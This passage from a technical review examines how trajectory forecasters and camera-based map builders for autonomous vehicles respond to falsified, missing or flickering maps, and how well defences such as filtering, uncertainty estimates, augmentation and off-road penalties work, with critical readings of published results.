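| AgentFormer | 1.45 / 2.86 | 2.59 / 6.10 | 2.31 / 5.26 | 1.70 / 3.73 |
| PGP | 0.94 / 1.55 | 1.61 / 3.58 | – | 1.26 / 2.92 |
| LaPred | 1.22 / 2.24 | 1.73 / 3.91 | – | 1.41 / 2.93 |

The strongest attack more than doubled FDE for three of the forecasters and raised LaPred's by 75%. The black-box attack raised FDE by 24–31% for three of them and by 88% for PGP. The abstract's range of 29–110% comes from averaging the different attacks on each forecaster, which gives increases from 29% for LaPred's ADE to 110% for PGP's FDE.

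These percentages can't show whether image maps or lane points are safer, because a pixel change of 0.03 and a shift of 1 m have no common scale. PGP had the largest percentage increase in FDE, but its error under attack was smaller than Trajectron++'s error with the true map.

The attack moved PGP's best predicted endpoint 2 m farther from the true one on average, although it could move no lane point more than about 1.4 m (1 m along each axis). The forecasts therefore did more than follow a slightly displaced lane. In examples from Zheng and colleagues, the attack made Trajectron++ predict a right turn for a vehicle that turned left, and PGP predict a left turn for one that drove straight on. Large errors were most common in turns at junctions, probably because a small change there can switch the forecast from one exit to another. In another example, the forecast had the correct direction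 but wrongly predicted that the vehicle would slow down.

The study doesn't compare the attacks with random changes of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage requires a deliberate search and how much any inaccurate map would cause.

LaPred may have held up better because the first layer of its map encoder is a one-dimensional convolution that mixes neighbouring points along each lane. If one point moves left and the next moves right, the two changes partly cancel. Zheng and colleagues removed the layer, retrained LaPred, and repeated the white-box attack on a subset of ten scenes. The attack increased FDE by 163%, compared with 93% for the original network.

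### Would anyone notice the change?

Zheng and colleagues call a shift of 1 m imperceptible because urban lanes in nuScenes are about 4 m wide, so every point stays inside its lane. HD maps are supposed to be accurate to within centimetres, so this is a generous standard. A car 2 m wide has 1 m to spare on each side of such a lane, so following a centreline shifted by 1 m would put its wheels on the lane marking.

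The limit also applies to each point separately, so it allows unrealistic lane shapes. If two neighbouring points are 2 m apart and the attack moves one 1 m left and the other 1 m right, the lane between them turns by 45 degrees. A simple check on how sharply each lane bends would flag this. The attack also doesn't change the lane directions in PGP's map, so they would no longer match the positions of the points.

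Smaller shifts are harder to dismiss. Zheng and colleagues repeated the white-box attack at half and a quarter of the original limits, and it still increased errors, but by less. With the black-box attack, a 25 cm shift was enough to affect PGP, but only larger shifts affected LaPred.

The faint pixel changes are easy to undo. Each pixel in a nuScenes map layer is either 0 or 1, so rounding the stored values would restore the original map exactly, as long as the car did this before cropping and rotating the image. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that filtering easily removes such changes, which is why they also designed the attack that flips pixels.

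The term "imperceptible" comes from research on photographs, where the aim is to fool a network without a person noticing. Nobody looks at each map a car downloads, so an attacker has to hide the change from software instead. A digital signature would reveal an edit of any size, unless the attacker also controlled the key used to sign the maps.

### Filtering and smoothing the map

Zheng and colleagues tested one defence for each map format, without retraining the forecasters. For image maps, they used a morphological filter with a square of 3 × 3 pixels. The filter removes specks smaller than the square (opening) and fills gaps smaller than the square (closing). Most real map features are larger, so they should survive. For lane points, they smoothed the coordinates along each lane, imitating LaPred's convolution.

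The table gives ADE and FDE in metres on the subset of ten scenes, under the strongest white-box attack.

| Forecaster | True map | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 / 2.64 | 2.05 / 5.02 | 1.32 / 2.75 |
| AgentFormer | 2.21 / 5.13 | 3.72 / 9.31 | 2.23 / 5.27 |
| PGP | 0.80 / 1.23 | 1.35 / 3.05 | 1.12 / 2.36 |
| LaPred | 1.10 / 2.04 | 1.71 / 3.93 | 1.01 / 3.28 |

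The filter removed almost all the damage for image maps. Smoothing removed only about a third of the increase in FDE for LaPred and slightly more for PGP.

The names Trajectron++ and AgentFormer may be swapped in this table, because Trajectron++ had much larger errors than AgentFormer on the full validation set but has smaller ones here. A swap wouldn't change the conclusion, since the filter worked for both. LaPred's average error with the defence, 1.01 m, also seems likely to be a misprint, because it is lower than the average error on the true map, while the final error is still 1.24 m higher than on the true map.

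The suspicious figure matters because Zheng and colleagues report that smoothing reduced the impact of the attacks by 25%, which matches the average fall in the four errors for PGP and LaPred. Without LaPred's ADE, the average fall is about 19%.

The more serious weakness is that the attacker didn't know about the defence. The researchers computed the false maps against the undefended forecasters and cleaned them afterwards. An attacker who expected the filter could use solid blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, which opening leaves intact, and could fit five of them within the limit of 50 flipped pixels. Against smoothing, the attacker could move a whole stretch of lane in the same direction. Such changes might do less damage than unrestricted ones, but we can't tell from these results.

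The experiment with LaPred's convolution is better evidence for smoothing because the attack used the gradients of the complete network, including the smoothing layer. The layer still helped, although the FDE of the network with smoothing nearly doubled under attack.

Zheng and colleagues say that smoothing doesn't affect predictions on a correct map, because real lanes are already smooth, but they give no figures. Any effect is probably small, because averaging points over 10 m of lane would pull the centreline of a bend with a 12.7 m radius inwards by about 0.3 m.

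### Is the map the weakest input?

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024), Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues compared changes to the map with changes to the other inputs of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. They trained both on a small version of nuScenes, changed each input by half its normal range, and measured the percentage increase in ADE. Both forecasters were hundreds of times more sensitive to the vehicle's history than to the map. Almost all of the sensitivity to history came from the latest position and velocity.

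The design of the forecasters explains this. The network in Trajectron++ predicts how a vehicle will accelerate and steer, and a simple model of motion then works out the path. Leaving out steering, the position after t seconds is

p(t) = p₀ + v₀t + (the effect of the predicted acceleration)

where p₀ and v₀ are the current position and velocity. An error in p₀ moves every predicted point by the same amount, and an error in v₀ grows with time, whatever the network has learned. AgentFormer predicts positions relative to the vehicle and adds the current position at the end, with much the same result.

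The size of the changes exaggerates the difference. If a forecast was originally 1 m off, shifting the starting point by 40 m, half the range of the position input, increases its error by about 4,000%. That increase is very weak evidence of which input the network relies on.

When Gibson and colleagues left the starting point of Trajectron++'s motion model unchanged, the median increase in error was 85.5% for changes to the map image and 83.4% for changes to the history. On this measure, the two inputs affect the network itself about equally. But a network can also react strongly to meaningless noise in an image, so this result doesn't prove that Trajectron++ uses the map to work out where the lanes go.

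Much smaller changes to the map image also increased the forecasters' error. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that increases the error. Changing each pixel by 0.01 raised the median error by about 17–18% for both forecasters, and a change of 0.1 raised it by 162% for Trajectron++ and 112% for AgentFormer. In one example, a change of 0.025 increased Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 m to 4.79 m. Gibson and colleagues suggest these tiny changes add up because an image has so many pixels.

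They also showed how a bad forecast could affect driving. A car following another vehicle at 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) used Trajectron++ to forecast the path of the vehicle ahead and a simple planner to stay at least 15 m behind it. After an attack on the map image, the forecast positions bunched together and the planner commanded an abrupt stop. But this attack changed pixel values by 20, which is 20 times the difference between an empty pixel and a full one. The example shows that a badly wrong forecast can stop a car, but not that an undetectable change to the map can do so.

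### When the map is missing altogether

Maps also fail without an attacker. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) tested forecasters on faults that the team had met when running such models in a real vehicle, including the loss of all road information. The forecasters received one second of history from the Waymo data and predicted the next eight seconds. The team then retrained them on the original data plus a copy with the road removed. The table gives minADE in metres.

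| Forecaster | Normal training, with road | Normal training, no road | Retrained, with road | Retrained, no road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 | 1.56 | 1.81 |

Removing the road from the map raised MotionCNN's error by 111% and MultiPath++'s by 72%. Much of the increase arose because the models had been trained with the road, rather than because they lacked the information it provided. After retraining without the road, MotionCNN's error was only 0.20 m higher than its original error with the road, compared with 1.54 m higher before retraining. For MultiPath++, retraining removed about half of the increase.

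Retraining raised MultiPath++'s error on normal data by 16%. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report that losing the road increased the retrained network's error by only 16%, but they measure this against the retrained network's already higher error on normal data. Without the road, the retrained network's error is 35% higher than the original network's error on normal data.

Some individual forecasts became more accurate when the road was removed from the input. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may not have learned the right relationships between the road and the traffic. They may be right, but almost any change to an imperfect forecaster's input will improve some predictions by luck.

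A missing map is also an easier problem than a false one. The software can detect an empty map and switch to a forecaster trained to work without one, but a false map gives no such signal.

### Maps built from the car's own cameras

Many developers are moving away from stored maps because these are expensive to make and go out of date. In online map construction, a neural network turns images from cameras around the car into a map of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings, each represented as a chain of points. MapTR is a widely used network of this kind. Anything that disturbs the cameras can disturb the map, even though there is no map server for an attacker to break into.

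Lou, Xu and colleagues found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) that online map-construction networks tend to draw roads as symmetric. They took 100 nuScenes scenes in which one edge of the road turns away while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork. Without interference, MapTR drew 31 of them as symmetric, and an older network, VectorMapNet, drew 60.

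This resembles the way forecasters fail on altered roads. Only about a fifth of the nuScenes scenes that Lou and colleagues classified were asymmetric, so the networks had learned mostly from symmetric ones. MapTR's design also contributes, because it uses each line on the map to help place the others. If something hides the edge that turns away, the network may fill the gap with a copy of the straight edge opposite.

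The researchers exploited this with a bright light or a printed pattern at the roadside. One version of the attack is meant to hide a turn, and the other makes the road edge appear to turn too early. They measured the effect with average precision, which scores how many real map lines the network finds and how many of its lines are correct. They also measured it with a planner that drives by the map.

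| Measure, on 100 asymmetric scenes | No interference | Light | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden turn: average precision for road boundaries | 48.9% | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| Hidden turn: scenes where the planner can't reach a goal | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Early turn: scenes with a plan that crosses the real road edge | 10% | 27% | 21% |

The maps were poor even without an attack, since the planner failed to reach a goal in more than a quarter of the scenes. Much of the light's effect on safety didn't depend on the symmetry bias. When the researchers tried random positions for the light and kept the most effective one, 22% of scenes had an unsafe plan, compared with 27% for their own method.

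Lou and colleagues repeated the attacks in eight places on closed roads, using a test car with six cameras. The light hid the turn in all eight places and the printed pattern hid it in seven, although MapTR missed one of the turns even without an attack. The early-turn attack worked in three places with the light and two with the pattern. These tests measured only the effect on the map, which the researchers computed from the recorded images, so the car didn't use it to drive.

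The researchers also attacked VAD, a network that builds a map and plans the car's path in one system. The average error of its planned path rose from 0.77 m to between 3.69 and 3.71 m across both versions of the attack and both kinds of interference. Because the errors were so similar, VAD may simply plan badly whenever something disturbs its cameras, rather than following the particular false road.

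None of these tests measured forecasts of other vehicles, but a hidden turn would probably cause errors in those forecasts too. If the map shows a straight road where the true path bends, a forecaster built to follow the map could not predict the turn. A forecaster that expects vehicles to go straight would make the same mistake even without the map, so it could not correct the map's error.

Adding lidar, which measures distances with a laser, reduced the problem without solving it. With cameras and lidar together, the network GeMap left a goal unreachable in 15% of scenes normally and in 27% with the light. Training MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetric scenes also cut the share of scenes with an unreachable goal, from 44% to 33% under the light but only to 41% with the printed pattern.

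This reliance on neighbouring lines can also protect the map. *TwinIR* (August 2026), a follow-up, reports that interference at a single point can fail because an unaffected boundary preserves the shape of the road.

A vehicle can build a wrong map even without an obvious object at the roadside. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for realistic changes, such as shadows and wet patches, that mislead the mapping model MapTR without altering the road layout. These changes suppressed 57.7% of its road-boundary detections. Standard image-cleaning methods recovered 54–81% of the detections lost to pixel noise, but only 19–36% of those lost to the realistic changes. Similar failures also occurred in unmodified nuScenes images, so they can happen without an attacker.

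### Maps that flicker

A camera-built map can also change from one moment to the next while the road stays the same. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 42 mapping networks and variants. The researchers took pairs of nearby moments from the same drive, matched the lines that represent the same real object, and checked whether each line was still there, in the same place and with the same shape. They combined the results into a stability score out of 100.

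Accuracy was a poor guide to stability. MapTRv2 and StreamMapNet had similar accuracy scores (61.4 and 63.3) but different stability scores (73.9 and 91.9). Giving MapTR information from earlier moments raised its accuracy from 44.1 to 51.3 but lowered its stability from 71.6 to 66.6.

A forecaster reruns every fraction of a second, so a flickering map could make its predictions jump. Shan and colleagues describe a case in which a car mistakes another vehicle's lane change for a collision course when the lane dividers on its map flicker. They offer this as an illustration and score only the maps, not the forecasts.

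### Telling the forecaster how uncertain the map is

Forecasts could improve if the forecaster's input included which parts of the map are unreliable. In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction*, Gu, Song and colleagues (2024) made several mapping networks estimate the uncertainty of their own output and passed these estimates to the forecaster along with the map. Forecasts on nuScenes improved by up to 15%.

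Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, looked at when this helps. For each scene, they calculated

Δθ = |θ₁ − θ₂|

where θ₁ is how far the vehicle turned in the last two seconds and θ₂ how far it turns in the next two. A value near zero means that it keeps going straight or keeps turning steadily. In the 52% of scenes with the lowest values, adding uncertainty made the forecast slightly worse, though the average error rose by only about 2 mm. It helped when the vehicle's motion was about to change. The history is a poor guide in those scenes, so the forecaster has more need of the map.

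A car can't compute Δθ in advance, because it depends on the future. Zhang and colleagues therefore make two forecasts, one with the uncertainty and one without, and train a small network to weight them.

Early versions of the method treated each coordinate's error as independent of the others. But if a badly calibrated camera shifts one point on a lane, it probably shifts the neighbouring points too. Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, describe the errors along a whole line with one covariance matrix, which records how the errors in different coordinates vary together:

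Σ = D + κLLᵀ

D contains each coordinate's independent error, L contains the errors that points share, and κ sets the weight of the shared errors during training. For a line with 50 points, this representation needs about a quarter as many numbers as a full matrix.

Gogoi and colleagues tested the method with the forecaster HiVT on nuScenes. The table gives minADE and minFDE in metres for six modes. MapTRv2-CL is a version of MapTRv2 that also draws lane centrelines.

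| Map given to HiVT | MapTR | MapTRv2-CL |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-built, no uncertainty | 0.40 / 0.84 | 0.38 / 0.78 |
| Camera-built, independent errors | 0.39 / 0.80 | 0.37 / 0.74 |
| Camera-built, shared errors | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.66 |
| True map | 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.34 / 0.65 |

With MapTRv2-CL and shared errors, the forecasts were almost as good as with the true map. Some of that improvement came from the new training method, which also made the maps themselves more accurate, rather than from the uncertainty. With MapTR, about a third of the difference between independent and shared errors came from a better way of using the network's confidence in each line.

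*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports a similar gain with the same mapping network and forecaster. Using uncertainty about both the position and the meaning of map elements cut minADE by 8%, minFDE by 10% and the miss rate by 22%.

Ordinary mapping errors therefore reduce accuracy fairly little on average. Even the worst camera-built map in the table added only 7 cm to minADE. *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) even reports that DenseTNT was more accurate when trained on maps from MapTRv2's centreline version than on HD maps. Unlike the forecasters that Zheng and colleagues attacked, these forecasters had all trained on camera-built maps, so they had a chance to learn the usual errors.

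Uncertainty estimates may be much less useful against an attack, because a mapping network can have low uncertainty when its map is wrong. Lou and colleagues estimated MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. When it drew an asymmetric road as symmetric, its uncertainty was 0.178, compared with 0.464 when it drew a road as asymmetric. A forecaster that used these estimates would have given more weight to the false straight road than to a map that showed the turn.

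A car with both a stored map and a camera-built one could compare them, since an attacker would then have to falsify both in the same way. But the comparison could catch only large differences. Gogoi and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting a camera-built line as correct if it lies within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m of the real one, depending on how strict the test is. With errors of that size, the car could notice a missing turn but would struggle to detect a lane shifted by 1 m.

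## How far does training on altered roads repair a forecaster?

Training LaneGCN on altered roads removed almost a third of its failures under the scene attack without changing its average accuracy on ordinary scenes. But it still predicted paths that left the road in 46% of attacked scenes, and Bahari and colleagues report results only for the kinds of bend it had trained on. Other researchers have trained forecasters on bent or simulated roads and tested them on ordinary real ones, where errors fell by less than 10% or not at all.

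### Turning failures into training data

Augmentation means adding modified copies of existing examples to the training data. Bahari and colleagues applied it to a LaneGCN that had already finished its normal training:

1. Run the scene attack against the trained forecaster to generate altered roads.
2. Give each altered scene a pseudo-label by bending the recorded future in the same way as the road.
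3. Mix the altered scenes with the original training data.
4. Continue training on the mixture for 10 epochs (passes through the data).

The original data stays in the mixture because a network can lose what it learned before when it trains only on new data. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on Waymo scenes and then on Argoverse 2 alone, its Brier-minFDE improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but worsened by 0.52 on Waymo.

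The second step is an inference, because Bahari and colleagues don't explain how they labelled the altered scenes. Their supplement shows a "ground truth" path on the bent roads, so they probably bent the recorded future. They also don't report the ratio of altered to original scenes, whether they slowed the labels along with the history, or which recorded scenes supplied the training examples. If any of those scenes reappeared in the test, the improvement would be overstated.

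Bending the recorded future to follow the altered road produces a pseudo-label with the right direction but a doubtful speed. Suppose a vehicle drove straight at 9 m/s, and the attack adds the example smooth turn, where the speed limit is 9.3 m/s. After one, two and three seconds, the vehicle was 9, 18 and 27 m ahead of its starting point. The pseudo-label keeps those forward distances and moves the points 0.1, 3.8 and 9.2 m to the left, so the vehicle would have to cover a longer path in the same time.

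The bent path is longer than the straight one but takes the same time, so the vehicle in the label speeds up from 9 to 10.5 m/s through the bend. At the tightest point it is moving at about 9.8 m/s, which needs a sideways acceleration of 7.6 m/s², more than the 6.9 m/s² that the attack allows. Most real drivers would slow down. Unless the researchers corrected for this, they taught LaneGCN to accelerate through bends as well as follow them, and an off-road rate wouldn't show the acceleration.

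### Results by strength of bend

The table compares LaneGCN before and after the extra training. The falls are in percentage points, with the relative fall in brackets.

| Power of bend | HOR | Fall in HOR | SOR | Fall in SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% → 7% | 1 (13%) | 2% → 1% | 1 (50%) |
| 3 | 35% → 21% | 14 (40%) | 12% → 6% | 6 (50%) |
| 5 | 49% → 30% | 19 (39%) | 19% → 10% | 9 (47%) |
| 7 | 58% → 38% | 20 (34%) | 22% → 13% | 9 (41%) |
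| 9 (full) | 66% → 46% | 20 (30%) | 23% → 14% | 9 (39%) |

On the original scenes, ADE stayed at 1.35 m and FDE at 2.98 m. That is a good result, since retraining can easily reduce accuracy. When Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues retrained MultiPath++ to cope with missing roads, its error on normal data rose by 16%.

Bahari and colleagues say that the gains are higher in extreme cases. The absolute fall in HOR does grow, from 1 point to 20. But from power 3 upwards the relative fall shrinks from 40% to 30%, so the training removed a smaller share of failures on sharper bends. The power 1 results are weak evidence for either trend because the published rates are rounded to whole numbers. A change from 8% to 7% could be a relative fall of anything from zero to 24%.

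The paper's headline claim of a 30–40% reduction in the off-road rate comes from two results at full strength, a 30% reduction in HOR and a 39% reduction in SOR.

The improvement can also be measured by how much gentler the bends would have to be for the original forecaster to do as well. Interpolation between its results at powers 3 and 5 gives the original LaneGCN an HOR of 46% at a power of about 4.6. For a smooth turn with the example's other settings, that power produces a bend of about 25 degrees instead of 42, so the extra training helped about as much as taking 17 degrees off the sharpest bends.

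The remaining failures were almost as severe as before. The average share of off-road points in a failed forecast (SOR divided by HOR) fell only from 35% to 30% at full strength, or from about 10 points in 30 to 9. The retrained LaneGCN failed in roughly 56% of scenes, excluding those where a forecast can hardly fail.

### Did the attack search again?

Bahari and colleagues don't say whether they searched for new bends that defeat the retrained forecaster or reused the bends that had defeated the original LaneGCN. If they searched for new ones, the 46% is comparable with the original 66%. If they reused the old ones, the 46% is too favourable, because those are no longer the worst bends for the retrained network.

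In the transfer experiment, WIMP had an HOR of 63% when the attack searched for bends against it, but the figure could be as low as 40% when the attack chose bends against LaneGCN. WIMP's score could thus improve by up to 23 points without any repair, because the attack had targeted another network. LaneGCN's score also improved in the same way, by 20 points.

Reusing bends probably doesn't explain all of that improvement. The retrained LaneGCN is much more like the original than WIMP is, so bends that defeated the original should transfer well to the retrained version. The retrained forecaster also did visibly better in a test that involved no search, in which the researchers varied the bends step by step in 100 random scenes. The improvement is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

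The same issue affects the training. If the researchers generated the altered scenes only once, the network could learn to handle those bends but become weak on others. Adversarial training usually repeats the attack as the network changes, so the network keeps training on examples it still gets wrong. Repeating the attack here might have made the ten epochs more effective.

### Would it work on an unfamiliar bend?

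The training and test bends came from the same three formulas, so the retrained LaneGCN may have learned those shapes rather than how to follow a road. The shapes are also similar to one another, since they all begin 5 m ahead of the vehicle and a ripple road looks much like a smooth turn within a three-second forecast.

Several simple tests would help to settle this. One could start the bend 15 m ahead instead of 5 m. Another could train the forecaster on two shapes and test it on the third, although the shapes are similar enough to make this fairly easy. Bahari and colleagues already had two better tests, the lane merges they added to the attack and the real streets where the original LaneGCN had failed, but they report no results for the retrained forecaster on either. A correct forecast on South Street in New York would have been more persuasive than lowering the HOR by another few points.

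The experiment establishes that LaneGCN's design allows it to follow a sharp bend after a straight history. In one published example, the original forecaster carries straight on and the retrained one turns with the road. The retrained forecaster must have taken the bend from the map or the surrounding traffic. The result supports the explanation that ordinary training data contains too few such cases. The paper doesn't test whether the retrained forecaster is easier to mislead with a falsified map.

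Hallgarten and colleagues chose not to use augmentation because, they argue, it "only alleviates the problem slightly". They rely on the 2022 results and ran no augmentation experiment of their own. "Slightly" seems too dismissive for a 30% reduction in failures with no loss of accuracy, but they are right that most of the problem remains. Changes to the forecaster itself have achieved much lower off-road rates without training on altered roads. Hallgarten and colleagues' lane-based coordinates kept ORP below 4% on such roads, and Abouelazm and colleagues cut HPTR's HOR from 66% to 1% by making it predict paths between the road's boundaries.

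### Letting a planner drive the bent roads

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training on Synthetic Driving Data for Trajectory Prediction*, bent roads with the scene attack's method but produced the labels differently. They had a rule-based planner drive a simulated car along the bent roads and used its path as the true future. They object that transforming paths geometrically takes too little account of whether the result is feasible or realistic.

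The planner chooses accelerations that keep this cost low:

C = 5a² + 5κv² + (v − v_d)²

Here a is the acceleration, v the speed, κ the curvature of the road and v_d the car's target speed, between 6 and 15 m/s. The middle term penalises sideways acceleration, so the car slows for bends. At a steady speed, the cost is lowest when v = v_d / (1 + 5κ). On the tightest part of the example smooth turn, where κ is 0.079 per metre, a car with a target speed of 12 m/s would settle at 8.6 m/s.

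This is more realistic than a vehicle that accelerates through the bend, but it doesn't guarantee a feasible path. The simulation penalizes high cornering speeds but doesn't forbid them, so a car with a target speed of 15 m/s would slow only to 10.8 m/s on the same bend, which is too fast for its tyres. The simulated car also drives alone, so a forecaster can't learn about other traffic from these scenes.

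The printed settings for the bends can't be right for normal roads. They include an exponent of 20, with which even the mildest bend would turn the road by 63 degrees, at a radius of less than 3 m. If the 20 is a misprint for 2.0, the bends range from 11 to 63 degrees.

Li and colleagues generated 370,000 scenes in 20 hours of computing, 205,000 on Argoverse's original maps and 165,000 on bent ones. They used most of the scenes for pre-training, in which a network learns a preliminary task before its real one. They hid either the car's path or half of the lanes, trained the network to reconstruct what was missing, and then trained it to forecast on real data. They wanted the network to learn how lanes and paths fit together without copying the planner's driving style.

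They tested the forecaster DenseTNT on real Argoverse validation scenes, scoring the best of six modes:

| Training | Miss rate | minFDE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 9.73% | 1.067 m | 0.805 m |
| Synthetic scenes mixed with the real data | 9.45% | 1.057 m | 0.743 m |
| Pre-training on hidden paths | 9.24% | 1.026 m | 0.738 m |
| Pre-training on hidden lanes, original maps only | 9.40% | 1.052 m | 0.769 m |
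| Pre-training on hidden lanes, original and bent maps | 9.20% | 1.034 m | 0.757 m |

Pre-training on hidden paths cut minFDE by 3.8% and minADE by 8.3% (the abstract swaps these two figures). Mixing the synthetic scenes with the real ones, which is closer to scene-attack augmentation, cut minFDE by only 1.0%.

The last two rows compare training with and without the bent roads, and the difference is small. Adding them reduced minFDE by 1.7 cm and the miss rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is about 80 of the 39,000 validation scenes. Even this improvement may not be due to the bends, because the version with bent maps also had 165,000 more training scenes. Replacing the bent scenes with the same number of extra scenes on original maps would have separated the two effects.

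Sharp unfamiliar bends are probably too rare in Argoverse's validation scenes to affect the average much, so a small gain on these scenes doesn't mean that bent roads are poor training material. The benefit should appear on altered roads or on real sharp bends, but Li and colleagues report no off-road rate on either.

### Roads built in a simulator

Artificial roads can also be generated without a recorded road as the starting point. Feng and colleagues used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that assembles roads from standard blocks, to create 30,000 scenarios with two blocks each and dense traffic. They trained AutoBot on these scenarios and then on nuScenes. Its minADE on real scenes from nuScenes was 1.30 m, compared with 1.28 m without the simulated data. When AutoBot was trained only on the simulated scenarios, its minADE was 8.36 m.

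They attribute the lack of benefit to differences between simulated and real driving, and to the simple, uniform scenarios. A road made from two blocks probably adds little variety. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about artificial traffic on real maps, where hand-written rules such as constant acceleration miss complex motion and close interactions. Feng and colleagues got a much larger gain from real data, cutting MTR's error on nuScenes by about a fifth when they added the two other datasets.

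Training on simulated roads has helped more when the test roads had the same unusual feature. *WorkIng* (2026) combines recordings of real highway work zones with work zones built in CARLA, another driving simulator. Adding the simulated scenes to the real training data reduced the error of planned paths on real work-zone roads by 7–15% and the collision rate by 18–45%. Both networks tested, VAD-Tiny and UniAD-Tiny, improved in every comparison. The largest drop in collision rate was UniAD-Tiny's by day, from 2.14% to 1.17%. Training on simulated scenes alone failed here too, with errors of 7–9 m.

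These networks plan the car's own path rather than forecast other vehicles' paths from a map, so the figures may not apply to forecasters. Still, the earlier gains may have been so small because the forecasting studies tested mainly on ordinary driving, whereas *WorkIng* tested on the kind of road that the artificial data was meant to cover.

Generative models, which learn to draw new maps from existing ones, could also supply roads. Bahari and colleagues chose formulas instead because such models can introduce flaws and, in their view, can't go beyond the roads in their training data. Being limited to those roads is a serious problem for a model trained on Pittsburgh and Miami, but less so for one trained on maps from many countries. Such training is practical because maps are much easier to obtain than recorded traffic. Real maps could also be used without a generative model. A planner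 like the one Li and colleagues used could drive the OpenStreetMap roads Bahari and colleagues collected, giving a forecaster real bends from four more places to train on without new recordings.

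## Can penalties and road-aligned coordinates do better than more data?

Converting a forecaster's inputs and outputs to lane coordinates, or making it predict paths between the road's edges, fixes far more failures under the scene attack than adding training data does. Penalizing forecasts that leave the road helps only modestly. The two more effective methods make forecasts slightly less accurate on ordinary roads. They also make forecasts depend heavily on the map, which probably makes a falsified map more harmful.

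### Penalising every path that leaves the road

The simplest repair changes only the training. "Winner takes all" training corrects one mode per example, so Rahimi and Alahi added a loss that applies to all of them:

L_off = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ max(φ(yᵢₜ) + m, 0)

M is the number of modes, and yᵢₜ is the position that mode i predicts for time t. φ is the signed distance to the nearest road edge, negative on the road and positive off it. The margin m makes the penalty start slightly before the edge.

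In the earlier invented forecast, two points of one mode lay 1 and 4 m beyond the edge, and the other mode stayed on the road. With a margin of 0.5 m, and all the other points well inside the road, the loss is (1.5 + 4.5) / 2 = 3. Moving the worst point 1 m closer to the road lowers the loss to 2.5. The signed distance has a gradient everywhere off the road, unlike a yes-or-no off-road check, and following that gradient leads to the nearest edge.

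To compute φ, the software measures the distance from the point to every edge of the drivable area and keeps the smallest. It then draws a ray from the point and counts the edges the ray crosses. An odd number means the point is on the road.

A path on the wrong side of the road has no off-road penalty, so Rahimi and Alahi added a second loss for direction. For each predicted point, it looks for the centreline point with the lowest value of

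δ = max(distance − m_d, 0) + max(difference in heading − m_θ, 0)

where m_d and m_θ are margins. Suppose both are zero and a vehicle drives against the traffic, 3.5 m from the lane it should be in. Matching it to the oncoming lane costs 3.1 (half a turn, in radians), and matching it to the correct lane costs 3.5 (metres), so the penalty is 3.1. Searching all centrelines instead of taking the nearest one matters at junctions, where lanes with different directions cross.

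A third loss rewards modes for spreading out, but counts only those that stay on the road. Without that condition, a network could increase the reward by predicting paths that leave the road.

The table gives the summed overshoot on altered roads, averaged over the modes and all the bends.

| Forecaster and dataset | No added loss | Off-road loss | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 4.69 | 3.34 (−29%) | 3.09 (−34%) |
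| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 1.19 | 1.01 (−15%) | 0.80 (−33%) |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 8.89 | 7.41 (−17%) | 6.93 (−22%) |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 4.16 | 1.69 (−59%) | 3.53 (−15%) |
| Average fall | – | 30% | 26% |

The abstract reports a 37% reduction on attacked scenes. That figure matches the average only if one takes the better variant in each row, using all three losses in the first three rows and the off-road loss alone in the last. Using all three losses throughout gives 26%, and using only the off-road loss gives 30%. The reported 47% reduction on original scenes also appears to come from choosing the best variant each time, since all three losses together give about 40%.

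Much of the improvement is on ordinary roads. On nuScenes, the off-road loss mainly reduced the overshoot that Wayformer already had on those roads. The overshoot added by bending the roads fell only 5%, from 6.16 to 5.83. Wayformer on Argoverse 2 is the exception, because there the overshoot added by the bends fell from 3.48 to 1.41.

This pattern makes sense because the loss applies only during training, on ordinary roads. It teaches the network to keep all its paths on those roads, but after training, nothing checks whether its paths stay on a new road.

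Wayformer did worse on Argoverse 2 with all three losses combined than with the off-road loss alone, possibly because the training schedules differed. Rahimi and Alahi trained the off-road version from scratch. The diversity loss made training from scratch unstable, so they used the combined losses only during ten epochs of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this may have limited the gains.

The off-road loss hardly reduced accuracy. Wayformer's minADE on Argoverse 2 stayed at 0.87 m, and AutoBots' improved from 0.92 to 0.86 m. With all three losses, minADE changed by −1% to +5%. The network itself stays the same, so forecasts take no longer to compute.

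### Newer penalties

A path traces the centre of a vehicle, which can stay on the road while a wheel leaves it. A car 2 m wide whose centre is 0.5 m inside the road's edge overhangs it by 0.5 m. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), a system that plans a car's own route, therefore applies the penalty to the vehicle's whole outline, with a margin of 0.15 m. Its developers fine-tuned only the last part of the network, which produces the path.

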